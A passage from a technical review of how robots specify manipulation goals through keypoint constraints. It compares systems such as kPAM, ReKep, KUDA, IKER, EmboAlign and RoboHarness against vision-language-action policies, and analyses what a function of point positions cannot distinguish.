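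A wiping trial counted as a success if the eraser stayed within 2 cm of its intended line and pressed with at least 5 N, so the result doesn't show how often the writing came off.

### Rope, cubes and coffee beans

A robot can't grasp a pile of coffee beans as one object, and a push moves each bean differently. *KUDA* (Liu, Zhang and Li, 2025) replaces the rigid-grasp formula with neural networks that predict how objects respond to a push. It uses four networks trained in simulation, one each for rope, cubes, granular piles and a T-shaped block.

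The goal is simpler than in ReKep. GPT-4o receives an image with numbered points, selects some of them, and gives each one a target, in the form of a reference point plus an offset. The cost is the sum of the distances between the points and their targets:

‖o₁ − p₁‖ + ‖o₂ − p₂‖ + …

A planner tries many random variations of a sequence of pushes, predicts the outcome of each with the network, and favours the ones with the lowest cost. After a series of pushes, GPT-4o receives a new image and writes new targets. This helped with the coffee beans, because the first few targets left some beans outside the pile.

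Because the targets are costs, they don't have to be achievable. Suppose the task is to straighten a 30 cm rope, and GPT-4o places the targets for its ends 36 cm apart. The cost can't fall below 6 cm, and it reaches 6 cm only when the rope lies straight between the targets, which is the desired result. Placing the targets too close together is worse, because with targets 24 cm apart, the cost can reach zero while the middle of the rope still bows out.

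KUDA succeeded far more often than MOKA and VoxPoser, which also used GPT-4o. Each task had ten trials.

| Task | KUDA | MOKA | VoxPoser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straighten a rope | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Gather cubes | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Move one cube to a mark | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Gather coffee beans | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Move coffee beans to a mark | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Move a T-shaped block | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total, out of 60 | 48 | 8 | 8 |

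MOKA did reasonably well only with the single cube, where predicting how objects respond to a push matters least. The comparison shows that a dynamics model is useful when one exists for the object, but a new kind of object may need a new network.

GPT-4o also needed help with the targets. In a separate test with the rope, the robot succeeded in two of ten trials with no solved examples in the prompt, and in all ten when software added the three most similar examples from a human-written library. With five examples, it succeeded in seven, apparently because the extra ones were less relevant.

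### A goal as a reward

IKER uses keypoint targets to train a policy instead of giving them to a planner. In *A Real-to-Sim-to-Real Approach to Robotic Manipulation*, Patel, Yin and colleagues (2025) film each object from all sides to build a 3D model, and recreate the scene in a simulator. GPT-4o chooses an object to move and writes code for the final positions of its keypoints. The reward rises as the gripper approaches the object and as the keypoints approach their targets, with a bonus for keeping them there and penalties for dropping the object or using too much force. Reinforcement learning in the simulator takes about five minutes, and the real robot runs the resulting policy at 10 Hz.

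After each step, GPT-4o receives a new image along with the earlier images and code, and either writes a new reward or declares the task finished. In one demonstration, the robot failed to grasp a book because it was too large. GPT-4o then changed the plan, and the robot pushed the book aside before grasping it and putting it on the shelf.

Patel and colleagues tested goals written by GPT-4o and by people, both as keypoint positions and as object poses. The table shows real-robot successes out of ten for each task.

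| Task | GPT-4o, keypoints | GPT-4o, pose | People, keypoints | People, pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place a shoe on a rack | 7 | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| Push a shoe next to its pair | 6 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Push a book | 6 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Reorient a book on a shelf | 7 | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| Total, out of 40 | 26 | 10 | 31 | 30 |

When people wrote the goals, keypoints had no real advantage over poses. Keypoints did better only when GPT-4o wrote the goals, which fits CoPa's finding that GPT-4V was poor at writing target poses. These tasks used known objects with full 3D models, though, so the test doesn't address kPAM's argument that a pose transfers badly to objects of other shapes.

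A policy trained in simulation also depends on how well the simulator matches the real environment. Patel and colleagues varied friction, mass, shape and grasp during training so that the policy wouldn't rely on exact values. Without this variation, successful shoe placements fell from eight to five out of ten, and successful pushes fell from seven to two.

Errors added up over longer tasks. When the robot had to push a box off a shoe rack and then place two shoes there, it completed the first step in eight of ten runs, the second in five and the third in four. VoxPoser completed the same steps in five, one and zero runs, although Patel and colleagues gave it the full plan and the true positions of the objects.

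### Starting from a generated video

A solver that improves a path in small steps can get stuck on the wrong side of an obstacle. *EmboAlign*, from March 2026, uses a video generator to suggest a better starting path. The generator produces several videos of the task from an instruction and a photograph of the scene, while a VLM writes keypoint constraints in ReKep's style.

Another model, V-JEPA 2, ranks the videos by how predictable their motion is, since impossible events such as a vanishing block are hard to predict. Starting with the most predictable video, the software tracks the keypoints, estimates their depth, and adds up the constraint violations. It accepts the first video whose total is below a threshold. In the test with stacked blocks, this check rejected a video in which the wrong block moved.

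Under the rigid-grasp assumption, the object's motion in the chosen video determines a path for the gripper. A solver then corrects this path by minimizing

Σ max(0, f(kₜ))² + w Σ ‖Gₜ − Gₜ⁰‖².

The first sum runs over all constraints f and all moments t, and penalizes only violations. The second sum keeps each gripper pose Gₜ near the pose Gₜ⁰ from the video. The weight w sets the balance between the two sums.

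Taken literally, the first sum has a flaw because *EmboAlign* doesn't distinguish between sub-goal and path constraints. A condition such as "the block is on the target" counts as violated from the start of even a perfect video. The first sum therefore favors moving the block to the target too early, and only the second sum and the other constraints counteract this.

The method worked well in practice. Over six real-robot tasks with ten trials each, *EmboAlign* succeeded in 41 of 60 trials. ReKep succeeded in 13, and NovaFlow, which follows generated videos without constraints, in 15. Removing parts of the system shows where the gain came from:

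| Version | Successes, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Constraints without video | 17 |
| Video without constraints | 14 |
| Constraints only select the video | 29 |
| Constraints select the video and correct the path | 41 |

*EmboAlign*'s largest gain over ReKep was in placing a block without touching a water bottle, where it succeeded eight times and ReKep once. *EmboAlign* attributes this to ReKep's sensitivity to its starting path, but Huang and colleagues found that ReKep's solver caused relatively few failures. Both can be right, because a bottle in the way rules out many paths that would be acceptable on an open table.

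*EmboAlign* also depends on video quality. With two other generators, successes fell to 33 and 32. Of the 19 failures with the best generator, six came from faulty videos that had passed the constraint check.

### Coding agents that call a solver

Qu and colleagues' RoboHarness turns the solver into a tool that a language model can call. The model specifies a relation between points, and the software samples gripper poses that satisfy it, discarding any for which it can't find suitable joint angles. It then plans a path to one of the remaining poses and moves the arm. RoboHarness also relies on the rigid-grasp assumption, but its model can choose the next relation after seeing the result, whereas ReKep sets the stages at the start.

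Some agents don't use constraints. In *SOLVE* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the language model writes up to five gripper poses per call, and a planner joins them with straight lines. The model can call a tool to get the 3D position of any pixel, so it doesn't have to estimate coordinates. Li and colleagues report high success rates on a real robot, which suggests that newer models with measuring tools can write usable poses, unlike GPT-4V in CoPa's tests. But a list of gripper poses applies to one object in one place, and a person reading it can't easily tell which relation between the objects it is meant to achieve.

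Letting the agent decide everything is riskier for path constraints, which must hold even when the agent isn't observing the scene. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) found that an agent avoided collisions much more often when its motion tools planned around obstacles than when it had to rely on its own reasoning. It concludes that the tools should enforce such constraints.

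### When the goal is right and the robot still fails

IKER's results, like ReKep's, roughly separate specification errors from execution errors. With human-written keypoint goals, IKER failed in 9 of 40 real trials, presumably because of execution. With GPT-4o's goals it failed in 14, so mistakes in the goals probably caused about five more failures. Perception errors, such as missed objects, caused half of KUDA's 12 failures.

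Sometimes the goal is correct but no reachable pose satisfies it. Suppose the cup is on a high shelf and the arm can bring the spout only to within 15 cm of its target. ReKep's software implements constraints as penalties with large weights, and it also penalizes unreachable poses instead of ruling them out, so the solver still returns a pose. If the constraint outweighs reachability, the arm can't reach that pose and the stage never ends.

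If reachability outweighs the sub-goal constraint in the solver, the arm stops 15 cm short. The software checks only whether the gripper has arrived at the solver's pose, so it moves on to pouring even though the constraint doesn't hold. The path constraint "spout directly above the opening" would then catch the error, if GPT-4o wrote one. SOLVE handles this case more simply by stopping the robot before a pose the planner can't reach and telling the model which pose failed.

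A goal can also be impossible because of the objects' shapes. Gao and Tedrake acknowledge that kPAM 2.0 can't detect that a peg is too large for its hole. The keypoints give the position and direction of each part but not its width, so the controller lacks the information it would need to stop the attempt.

When the tracker loses a keypoint, the goal stays the same but is evaluated with the wrong position. If the arm hides the spout and the tracker jumps to a similar spot on the cup, the teapot may appear to have tipped over, and ReKep will go back a stage unnecessarily. Tracking was so unreliable for repeatedly folded clothes that Huang and colleagues switched it off in their tests with eight kinds of garment, so the robot had to fold them without updated keypoints.

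After the grasp, kPAM 2.0 computes the keypoints from the arm's joint angles, which don't show whether the object has slipped. If a peg slips by 5 mm, the keypoint at its end is wrong by 5 mm. Gao and Tedrake suggest using an external camera to detect such slips. IKER tracks the object with cameras, but many of its failures arose because the real grasp differed from the one in the simulator, so the policy had to move an object held in an unfamiliar way.

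## How well the same goal carries over to new objects

A category-level goal should work on objects that its author never saw. Robotics papers often report success rates on "unseen objects" as evidence of this, but the phrase covers changes that vary widely in difficulty. If the goal is to hang a mug by its handle, the changes range from moving the mug to replacing it with a different kind of object.

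| Change | Example | What has to work |
|---|---|---|
| New position | The same mug, lying somewhere else | The solver has to find a different motion |
| New instance | An ordinary mug in another colour or a slightly different size | The perception software has to find the handle's centre on it |
| New shape or topology | A mug with a tiny handle, or with a handle shaped like an open hook | The handle's centre still has to exist, and placing it on the peg still has to make the mug hang |
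| New category | Scissors, which can hang by a finger loop | A person or a model has to choose a new point, and perhaps new relations |

kPAM's formulation handles a new position automatically, because its costs and constraints on the keypoints depend only on where those points end up. If someone moves the mug, one solution is to undo the displacement and then apply the original motion, as with TAX-Pose. The arm still has to be able to carry this out, and the software has to find the keypoints. A policy that maps images directly to actions has no such guarantee, and has to learn from examples what to do when the mug moves. The argument doesn't extend to a larger mug, because its keypoints are farther apart and no rigid motion turns one set into the other.

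A new object can have the same geometry as the one it replaces. *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025) tested two VLAs by replacing wooden blocks with foam or magnetic ones. A foam block can have its corners in the same places as a wooden one, so the same keypoint goal would apply to both.

### Shoes and mugs on a real robot

In 2019, Manuelli and colleagues tested kPAM on shoes and mugs that they had kept out of the training set.

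| Task | Training objects | Test objects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put shoes on a rack | 10 shoes | 20 shoes | 98 of 100 trials succeeded |
| Stand mugs on a shelf | 21 mugs | 40 mugs | 116 of 118 trials succeeded |
| Hang mugs by the handle | The same 21 mugs | 30 mugs | 100% with regular mugs, 50% with small ones |

Inaccurate keypoints caused both failures with the shoes, leading to a bad grasp in one and a wrong target motion in the other. Most of the remaining error in the shoes' positions arose because the gripper often shifted the shoe as it closed on the heel. Manuelli and colleagues estimate that without this shift, the heel and toe would almost always have landed within 1 cm of their targets.

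A trial counted as a success if the mug ended up upright on the shelf within 5 cm of its target. The error was under 3 cm in 97% of the trials that began with the mug upright and in 88% of those that began with it on its side. In one of the two failures, a child's mug ended up upside down. In the other, the keypoints were inaccurate and the gripper twisted the mug.

Hanging mugs requires more precision, because the handles are only 2 to 3 cm across. The robot hung all 25 regular mugs in every trial, but succeeded only half the time with five small mugs, whose handles measured less than 2 cm in height or width. (Manuelli and colleagues mention five trials per mug, which would make 150, but also a total of 120. Four trials per mug would fit that total, and would also allow a success rate of exactly 50% with the small mugs.)

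With the small mugs, the combined error from detection, grasping and arm movement could reach only about 1 to 1.5 cm before the handle missed the peg. A shift of less than a centimetre during the grasp or a detection error of 0.5 to 1 cm could be enough to cause a failure. The goal was still correct, since a small mug also hangs if the centre of its handle is on the peg. But the detector's training set contained no small mugs, so the trials can't show how much of the drop in success came from unfamiliar mugs rather than the tighter tolerance.

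These results are good evidence that a goal written once can work for many shoes or mugs. They are weaker evidence about mugs in general, because repeated trials with one mug aren't independent. If the system failed on one mug in nine, a random sample of 25 mugs would still have about a 5% chance of including none that it fails on. The trials also didn't compare the system with another method or test it on new categories of object.

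### Pouring from an unfamiliar teapot

Huang and colleagues compared ReKep, which used no demonstrations, with a neural network that learned to pour tea from 100 demonstrations in simulation. A script generated those demonstrations using the simulator's exact information. Each score in the table is the success rate over 100 simulated trials.

| Method | Familiar positions | New positions | New objects |
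|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on demonstrations | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| ReKep | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The learned policy did better than ReKep in the positions it had trained on, but its success rate fell by two-thirds when only the positions changed, and fell further with new objects. ReKep's three scores are close enough that the differences could be due to chance. Similar scores are expected because ReKep had no training on the task, so none of the positions were familiar to it.

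A network that learns from only 100 demonstrations is a much weaker baseline than a current VLA, which may have trained on thousands of hours of robot data. The simulator was also easier for ReKep than a real kitchen, where ReKep with generated constraints succeeded in only three of ten tea-pouring trials.

ReKep's closest test of new categories was folding eight kinds of garment with two arms. GPT-4o received the same general prompt for every garment and wrote a different plan for each kind. The plan for a sweater was to fold both sleeves at once and then bring the neck down to the bottom edge. Plans for some other garments used only one arm. Huang and colleagues counted a plan as correct if the robot could carry it out without crossing its arms and the garment would end up at half its original area or less.

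kPAM reuses the same goal across mugs. In the garment test, GPT-4o writes a new goal for each garment, and only the procedure for writing goals is reused. Success on a new category therefore depends on both the keypoints and GPT-4o's knowledge of how to fold, for example, a sweater or trousers.

### The tools in RoboHarness

Qu and colleagues rely even more on the model's knowledge. Their RoboHarness runs inside a coding agent such as Claude Code and has a language model click on points and specify relations between them.

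The software tracks each clicked point through the head camera's images using optical flow, which estimates how each part of an image moves. It gives the model 3D coordinates with x pointing forward from the camera, y to the left and z up, whichever robot is in use.

Each ready-made relation takes a certain number of movable points, on the gripper or a held object, and of fixed points elsewhere in the scene. The two fingertips and the gripper's centre are always available without a click. The main relations are:

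| Relation | Movable points | Fixed points |
|---|---|---|
| The points touch | 1 | 1 |
| The points lie on one line | 2 | 1 or 2 |
| A line is perpendicular to a plane | 2 | 3 |
| Two planes are parallel | 3 | 3 |
| A line is vertical | 2 | None |

The model can also write its own conditions on the coordinates. Hanging a mug would require this, because a click can't mark the empty centre of a handle. The model could, for example, click on two opposite sides of the handle's inner edge and require the midpoint between those points to lie on the peg.

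Besides making small corrections to the gripper's position, the model can turn the robot's base and raise or lower its body.

### Household tasks and a hundred objects

Qu and colleagues tested RoboHarness on the first ten tasks of the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition in simulated household work. With the language model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, RoboHarness averaged 44.5%. The best VLA in the comparison, Galaxea G0.5, scored 34.8%, the challenge winner 31.6%, and π0.5 28.1%.

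RoboHarness had the highest score on six of the ten tasks. Two of these, setting mousetraps and hiding Easter eggs, account for about 70% of its lead over G0.5. Each task had only five runs, and their scores varied a lot. The Easter-egg runs, for example, scored 1, 0, 0.78, 0.33 and 0. Judging by this spread, another set of runs could easily move RoboHarness's 44.5% average by four percentage points, and G0.5's average is probably about as uncertain. The lead of almost ten points is therefore encouraging but not conclusive.

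The hand-written prompts also included a procedure for each task. Qu and colleagues explain that the language models often made good plans but failed to account for the robot's body, so the robot knocked things over, fell or got stuck. The prompts therefore helped with the hardest part of the problem.

Navigation may also explain some of the lead. *Make Your VLA More Robust Without More Data By Interleaving Motion Planning* (Choe, Sangeetha et al., 2026) combined a VLA with software that searches for distant or hidden objects and plans a route to them. Without further training, this improved task progress by 113% over a leading VLA alone on BEHAVIOR-1K, the larger benchmark behind the challenge. RoboHarness also has tools for driving the robot to an object, which could have given it an advantage that has little to do with keypoint relations.

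In the second test, which is more directly about new objects, each system tried to pick up 100 objects, including an alarm clock, a zucchini and a French press. An attempt succeeded if the object rose by at least 5 cm. RoboHarness picked up 68 to 86 of the objects, depending on which of three language models it used.

Qu and colleagues single out one learned policy, Faster-WAM, which made 61 successful pickups. It is a world action model, meaning it learns to predict both how the scene will change and what the robot should do. But their object-by-object results show that π0.5 did better, with about 66 successes, only a couple fewer than RoboHarness with its weakest language model.

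The robots and scenes differed too. The learned policies worked at a cleared table with the object in the centre, in LIBERO, the simulated environment their developers had adapted them to. RoboHarness used a different robot, which had to stoop to pick the object up from the floor. It's hard to know which setting was easier. A ready-made picking function that Qu and colleagues also tested on the floor picked up only about one object in ten, so that setting was not easy for every method. But adapting a policy to LIBERO's few scenes may have made it worse with unfamiliar objects. Faster-WAM was trained on less than four hours of robot data.

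Even a fair version of this test would reveal little about goals, because lifting a French press by 5 cm requires a good place to grip but no specific relation between the press and another object.

### How VLAs do on new objects

Most other recent comparisons come from people who built one of the competing systems, and several favour systems with explicit goals. Shen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared their planning system, *TiPToP*, with π0.5-DROID, a VLA fine-tuned on 350 hours of demonstrations. TiPToP uses no robot training data and no keypoint goals. A VLM translates the instruction into relations such as On(crackers, tray), and a planner looks for grasps, placements and collision-free movements that achieve them. The planner can add steps that the instruction doesn't mention, such as moving a drink can that blocks the crackers.

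An external team ran some of the real-robot trials, in which TiPToP's success rate matched or exceeded the VLA's. Shen and colleagues also ran 9,000 simulated trials across nine tasks in MolmoSpaces, an independent benchmark. TiPToP beat every learned model that had not been trained on data from the benchmark's own distribution on five of the tasks. At least one of those models matched or beat it on the other four.

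The relation On(crackers, tray) works for almost any object because it doesn't refer to any of the object's parts. For the same reason, it can't specify that a mug should hang from a peg by its handle. TiPToP's default 3D model of an object is a convex hull, which would fill in the hole in the handle that the peg has to go through.

*Dex4D* (2026) is closer to a keypoint method. It trains a policy for a multi-fingered hand to move points on an object along paths taken from generated videos. On four real tasks with unseen objects, it succeeded 87.5% more often than the best of the other methods. These included π0.5-DROID, a vision-language-action model that did worse even though it used a two-fingered gripper, which the paper describes as much easier for these tasks.

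Some results are more favourable to VLAs. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), a benchmark on real robots, tested three pretrained VLAs (SmolVLA, π0 and π0.5) on objects with new shapes and colours. The models picked, placed and handled these objects about as well as they performed the tasks from their training. None averaged more than 35% over all eight new tasks, but some of those tasks required repeating an action a new number of times, and all the models did badly at those.

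*StellaVLA* (2026) gives a vision-language-action model one structured demonstration of the task at test time, without retraining. On a simulated benchmark's tests with unseen objects, the model had a success rate of 0.80 at all three levels of difficulty, although it had trained only on the easiest. This is an unusual kind of generalization because the demonstration shows the model what to achieve and how. RoboHarness's hand-written prompts give its language model similar help.

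How well a goal carries over depends heavily on how novel the object is. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tested a fine-tuned π0 and a planner that used a learned model to predict the results of its actions. The planner also received sub-goals from expert demonstrations.

| Tasks | Fine-tuned π0 | Planner with sub-goals |
|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| Close variants with familiar types of object | 25.0% | 98.8% |
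| New objects or movements | 2.5% | 10.0% |

Correct sub-goals may have helped the planner a lot with the close variants, but they weren't enough for the last group. Tasks in that group changed the objects or the movements, so the objects alone may not explain the failures.

Better training data can reduce the drop for VLAs. *Nexus-VLA* (2026) trained on robot data and videos of people. In simulation, it succeeded in 69.4% of trials with objects that had appeared only in the videos, compared with 40.8% for its baseline, and in 55.6% with objects that had appeared in neither source, compared with 31.6%. An object missing from a model's robot data may therefore still appear elsewhere in its training data, which makes it harder to compare models by their scores on "unseen objects".

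VLAs can now often transfer a familiar movement to a new object, so the collapse of the learned policy in ReKep's simulation no longer represents how they perform. The evidence that explicit goals still help is strongest when the robot has to move in a new way, for example because the object starts somewhere else or another object blocks it. None of these comparisons tests a current VLA against keypoint constraints on the same robot, with the same objects and equally detailed instructions.

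### What the goal contributes and what perception contributes

A keypoint goal keeps its meaning on a new object if its constraints are well chosen. "The handle's centre is on the peg" is still a correct instruction when the mug is in a different place, has a different colour or is smaller, and nobody has to collect new demonstrations. But as the earlier small mug example showed, three equally weighted targets taken from a larger mug can make the handle miss the peg even with perfect keypoints.

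Perception determines whether the robot applies the goal to the right place. kPAM's shelf trials used the same goal and detector for mugs that began upright and mugs that began on their sides, but the share of errors under 3 cm was nine percentage points lower for mugs on their sides. Detection and grasping are the most likely reasons. However, the gap is only a few trials, and the two groups of mugs differed because the gripper could pick up only 19 of the 40 mugs from the side.

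RoboHarness also compared language models using the same tools, and the number of objects picked up differed by up to 18. The model has to find the object, click on suitable points and react when a grasp fails, and the tools can't make up for a bad choice.

Crowded scenes make the same problem worse. *ManiAgent* (2025), which introduces a competing system, found that when many objects were close together, ReKep's keypoints often missed the target object and the grasp failed. *ZeroDex* (2026) reduced the influence of grasping by giving ReKep and MOKA the same software for controlling the arm and hand. Both still failed often, with average success rates of 0.55 for ReKep and 0.40 for MOKA.

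Accurately perceiving the goal's keypoints isn't always enough either. Shen and colleagues traced most of TiPToP's failures to unstable grasps. TiPToP observes the scene only once, before carrying out its whole plan, so it can't correct for an object that slips. kPAM had a similar problem when the gripper shifted a shoe.

The remedy depends on whether the goal itself is the problem. For kPAM's small mugs, a more accurate detector or a second look after the grasp could help without a change to the goal. A cup with no handle needs a different goal, however accurate the detector is.

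## What a function of point positions cannot distinguish

Keypoint constraints can specify any pose of a rigid object. Qu and colleagues defend this claim for RoboHarness with two propositions, that keypoint constraints can express any two-finger grasp of an object and that they can express any pose of a held object relative to another object. They therefore conclude that their toolset is "both minimal and complete". The propositions are nearly right, but they cover only poses, and many tasks depend on something else.

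### Any grasp and any placement

A grasp consists of two contact points on the object, a₁ and a₂, and the angle θ from which the gripper approaches. A third keypoint, a₃, can express θ. It is the point where a ray from c, the midpoint between a₁ and a₂, through the gripper's centre G meets the object's surface. The grasp then amounts to three constraints: the left fingertip touches a₁, the right touches a₂, and c, a₃ and G lie on one line.

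The fingertip positions fix five of the six numbers in the gripper's pose, but the gripper can still rotate about the line through a₁ and a₂. As it rotates, G moves in a circle that crosses the line through c and a₃ twice, once on each side of c. Qu and colleagues calculate θ from tan θ, which is the same for both crossings. Their definition of a₃ requires it to be on the same side of c as G, which rules out the wrong crossing, but RoboHarness's ready-made "linear" relation only requires the points to be collinear. For a cup on a table, the wrong solution would have the gripper reach up through the tabletop, so the planner should discard it. A more practical difficulty is that the language model can click only on points visible to the head camera, but the fingers close on opposite sides of the object, and one side is often hidden.

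The proof uses two non-parallel lines on the held object that must coincide with two lines on the other object. Once the first line is in place, the held object can still turn about that line and slide along it. The second line isn't parallel to the first, so only one turn makes it point the right way, and then only one slide makes it coincide with its target.

This works only if the lines have directions. Suppose one line is the x-axis and the other runs parallel to the y-axis through (0, 0, 1). The half-turn that sends (x, y, z) to (−x, −y, z) then reverses the direction of both lines but leaves each line where it was.

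Qu and colleagues' example of putting a key in a lock is worse. If one line runs along the key's shaft and the other crosses it at right angles in the plane of the key, four poses satisfy the undirected version. In one of the three wrong poses, the teeth are on the wrong side, and in the other two the key goes in handle first. The model can rule out all three by ordering the points on each line, so the second proposition's conclusion is correct if the gripper holds the object rigidly.

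### Same positions, same value

The main limit on keypoint goals follows from what a constraint is.

1. A constraint is a function f of the keypoints' positions. In ReKep, Huang and colleagues make it a stateless function, so it keeps no memory from one call to the next.
2. Take two situations, A and B, in which every keypoint has the same position. The function gets the same input both times, so f(A) = f(B).
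3. The condition f ≤ 0 is therefore true in both situations or false in both. The same goes for every other constraint in the goal, and costs come out equal too.
4. If A is a success and B is a failure, no goal of this kind can accept A and reject B.

In ReKep's tea-pouring task, the last stage requires the spout to be 5 cm above the cup's opening and tilted. An empty teapot can satisfy both conditions. It could also have passed Huang and colleagues' test, which counted a trial as a success if the teapot stayed upright until the pouring stage and ended up with its spout tilted over the cup. The eight successes in ten trials with human-written constraints therefore measure how often the robot moved the teapot correctly, whether or not any tea reached the cup.

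Keypoint goals carry over to new objects because they ignore differences between objects, as Manuelli and colleagues point out. If the task is to hang up mugs, the goal should treat thick-walled and thin-walled mugs alike. A keypoint goal is inadequate only when the task depends on a difference it ignores.

As with the empty teapot, we can test any keypoint goal by looking for a change that moves no keypoint but makes the task fail. For "the screw is in its hole with its head flush", a stripped thread is such a change, because the screw sits in the right place but holds nothing. Tightening a good screw does move it slightly, since the steel stretches by perhaps a few hundredths of a millimetre. But kPAM 2.0's camera located keypoints only to within about 5 mm, so a loose screw and a tight one can look identical to the robot. In practice, a keypoint goal cannot reliably distinguish two situations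 whose keypoint positions differ by less than the measurement error.

A function of point positions also cannot distinguish a clean table from one that is still stained after wiping, because the cloth ends in the same place whether it removed the stain or only passed over it.

Such cases are common in housework. For *BEHAVIOR-1K*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked 1,461 people what they wanted robots to do, and the activities in the survey included around 200 kinds of cleaning and over 200 kinds of cooking. Their simulator therefore records temperature, how soaked a cloth is, and whether something is sliced or broken, none of which can be determined from an object's pose. For food that can be cooked, it also records the highest temperature reached, which makes sense because a cooked apple can cool to the temperature of a raw one.

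However, some of the benchmark's conditions are geometric. For example, the simulator classifies a cloth as folded if marked keypoints on it are close together.

### More points, and points on the tea

Adding keypoints can fix some of these failures. For the oversized peg that Gao and Tedrake's kPAM 2.0 can't detect, two points on opposite sides of the peg, p₁ and p₂, and two on opposite sides of the hole, h₁ and h₂, are enough to state the missing condition for a round peg:

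‖p₁ − p₂‖ ≤ ‖h₁ − h₂‖.

But even a complete 3D shape, like those that kPAM-SC predicts, doesn't show whether there's any tea in a china teapot.

A point on the tea itself would help more. Let s be the height of the tea's surface in the cup and b the height of the cup's bottom. The constraint

0.06 − (s − b) ≤ 0

requires the tea to be at least 6 cm deep. An empty teapot can't satisfy it, so this is a real improvement on a condition about the spout.

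ReKep couldn't use this constraint as it stands. ReKep needs all keypoints to appear in the first image, when the cup is still empty and there is no tea surface to mark. Its solver would also treat the tea's surface as fixed, however far the robot tilted the teapot. The robot could still use the constraint to decide when to stop pouring if other software measured the tea level.

Liquids are also hard to label. Li and colleagues describe a goal in which a glass must contain enough orange juice, with juice available from two bottles. If the simulator treats the contents of each bottle as a separate object, the robot can fill the glass from both and still fail, because neither object alone fills it. BEHAVIOR-1K solves this by treating all the orange juice in an activity as one substance, so an activity can't specify that some of the juice is cold and some is hot.

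### Paths and speeds

An eraser's final position doesn't show where it has been. With a record of the path, a program could check that the eraser passed within 1 cm of every point of the writing, and so distinguish a board that the robot went over from one that it never touched. ReKep's path constraints can't express this check, because each one applies to a single moment and the check needs the whole path.

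Velocities and accelerations also require at least two moments. With them, a goal could set a speed limit, or distinguish a hammer blow from a gentle tap that ends in the same place. But they are computed from positions over time, so they add nothing to a complete record of the path. If an arm moves a full teapot and an empty one along the same path at the same speed, every function of that path has the same value for both. An eraser can also follow the same path whether it presses on the board or barely touches it, and only a force measurement would show the difference.

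### Upright is not the same as spill-free

Many constraints in this literature are proxy constraints, geometric conditions that stand in for non-geometric requirements. ReKep's prompt includes one and its reason: "the teapot must stay upright to avoid spilling".

Hynninen and Kyrki (2026), in *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots*, give a more direct condition. They treat the liquid's surface as flat and model its tilt as the swing of a pendulum. If β is the angle between the pendulum and the container's axis, the liquid in a round container of radius R rises at one side by

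R tan β.

It stays in as long as this is less than the distance from the resting surface to the rim.

For example, a mug with a radius of 4 cm, filled to 1 cm below the rim, has a largest safe angle of about 14°, whose tangent is 1/4. When the mug accelerates steadily sideways at a, the surface tilts by an angle whose tangent is a/g, where g is 9.8 m/s², so an upright mug spills at about 2.5 m/s². If the mug starts or stops abruptly, the liquid overshoots and can spill at roughly half that acceleration.

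A mug can spill while upright, and it can lean without spilling. At rest, the same mug filled to 3 cm below the rim can lean by almost 37°. At 4 m/s², the fuller mug spills if it is upright but not if it leans about 22° into the acceleration, because its axis then lines up with the pendulum. *Optimal Feed-Forward Control for Robotic Transportation of Solid and Liquid Materials* (2023) uses this effect by treating the tray's sideways motion as a disturbance and its tilt as the means of control. *A Solution to Slosh-free Robot Trajectory Optimization* (2022) also links the container's tilt to its movement. A constraint that kept the mug upright would forbid the tilting these methods use to prevent spills.

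The difference is greatest in an emergency. If someone steps in front of the arm, braking as hard as possible with an upright mug may throw hot coffee at them. Hynninen and Kyrki's system searches for the fastest stop that keeps the liquid in. It predicts how the liquid will move from the container's motion, without observing the liquid, on the assumption that the surface was parallel to the rim when braking began. But it needs the fill level, which the positions of points on the mug don't provide.

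Other proxies also fail in both directions:

| Requirement | Proxy | Proxy holds, requirement fails | Requirement holds, proxy fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tea stays in | The teapot is upright | A full teapot stops suddenly | A half-full teapot leans a little |
| There is tea in the cup | The spout is over the cup and tilted | The teapot is empty | Someone has already poured the tea |
| The screw is tight | Its head is flush with the surface | The thread is stripped | A washer holds the head up |
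| The board is clean | The eraser went over all of it | The ink is permanent | The only writing was in one corner, and the eraser covered just that |

Proxies are still useful. "Upright" is easy to check, and with a limit on acceleration it prevents most spills, though the two constraints slow the arm and rule out a few safe movements. Designers can choose a proxy that is stricter than necessary, as Hynninen and Kyrki do when they replace their limit on β with two stricter limits that are easier to compute. But a proxy is risky because it depends on unstated conditions. ReKep's prompt includes no fill level or maximum acceleration, so the constraint remains the same when someone fills the teapot to the brim.

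### Either shelf, and all the crumbs

Some requirements concern only positions but don't fit easily into a list of constraints. Every constraint in such a list has to hold, so the list means "and". To put a book on either of two shelves, a program needs "or", which it can write as

min(f₁, f₂) ≤ 0,

where f₁ ≤ 0 means that the book is on the upper shelf and f₂ ≤ 0 that it is on the lower one. ReKep's functions can include this, since they allow ordinary arithmetic on the keypoints. But a solver that improves its answer in small steps will tend to choose the nearer shelf, even if that shelf is full. *Optimal Constrained Task Planning as Mixed Integer Programming* (2022) handles discrete decisions with whole-number variables. For the book, one variable could be 0 for the upper shelf and 1 for the lower one, and the solver would choose its value along with the motion.

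The order of the stages is harder to leave unspecified. A robot can put away five toys in 120 equally good orders, but ReKep fixes one at the start. If the first toy is under the fourth, the robot has to plan again. A fixed sequence also can't express "wash the cup first if it's dirty", because the number of stages depends on what the robot finds.

"Wipe up all the crumbs" is harder still to state. For a known set of points, "all" can be expressed by requiring the largest of their constraint values to be zero or less. But ReKep sets the number of keypoints from the first image and merges candidates less than 8 cm apart, so a plateful of crumbs might become a single point. Crumbs under the plate would not get a point.

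### Predicates with geometry inside

Planning languages have long included "or" and "all". *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) describes the standard one, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), created for a 1998 competition. PDDL combines predicates using *and*, *or*, *not*, *imply*, *forall* and *exists*. *BEHAVIOR* (2021), the benchmark that preceded BEHAVIOR-1K, states household goals in a related language called BDDL. In BDDL, "every apple is cooked" is a single condition that stays the same for any number of apples.

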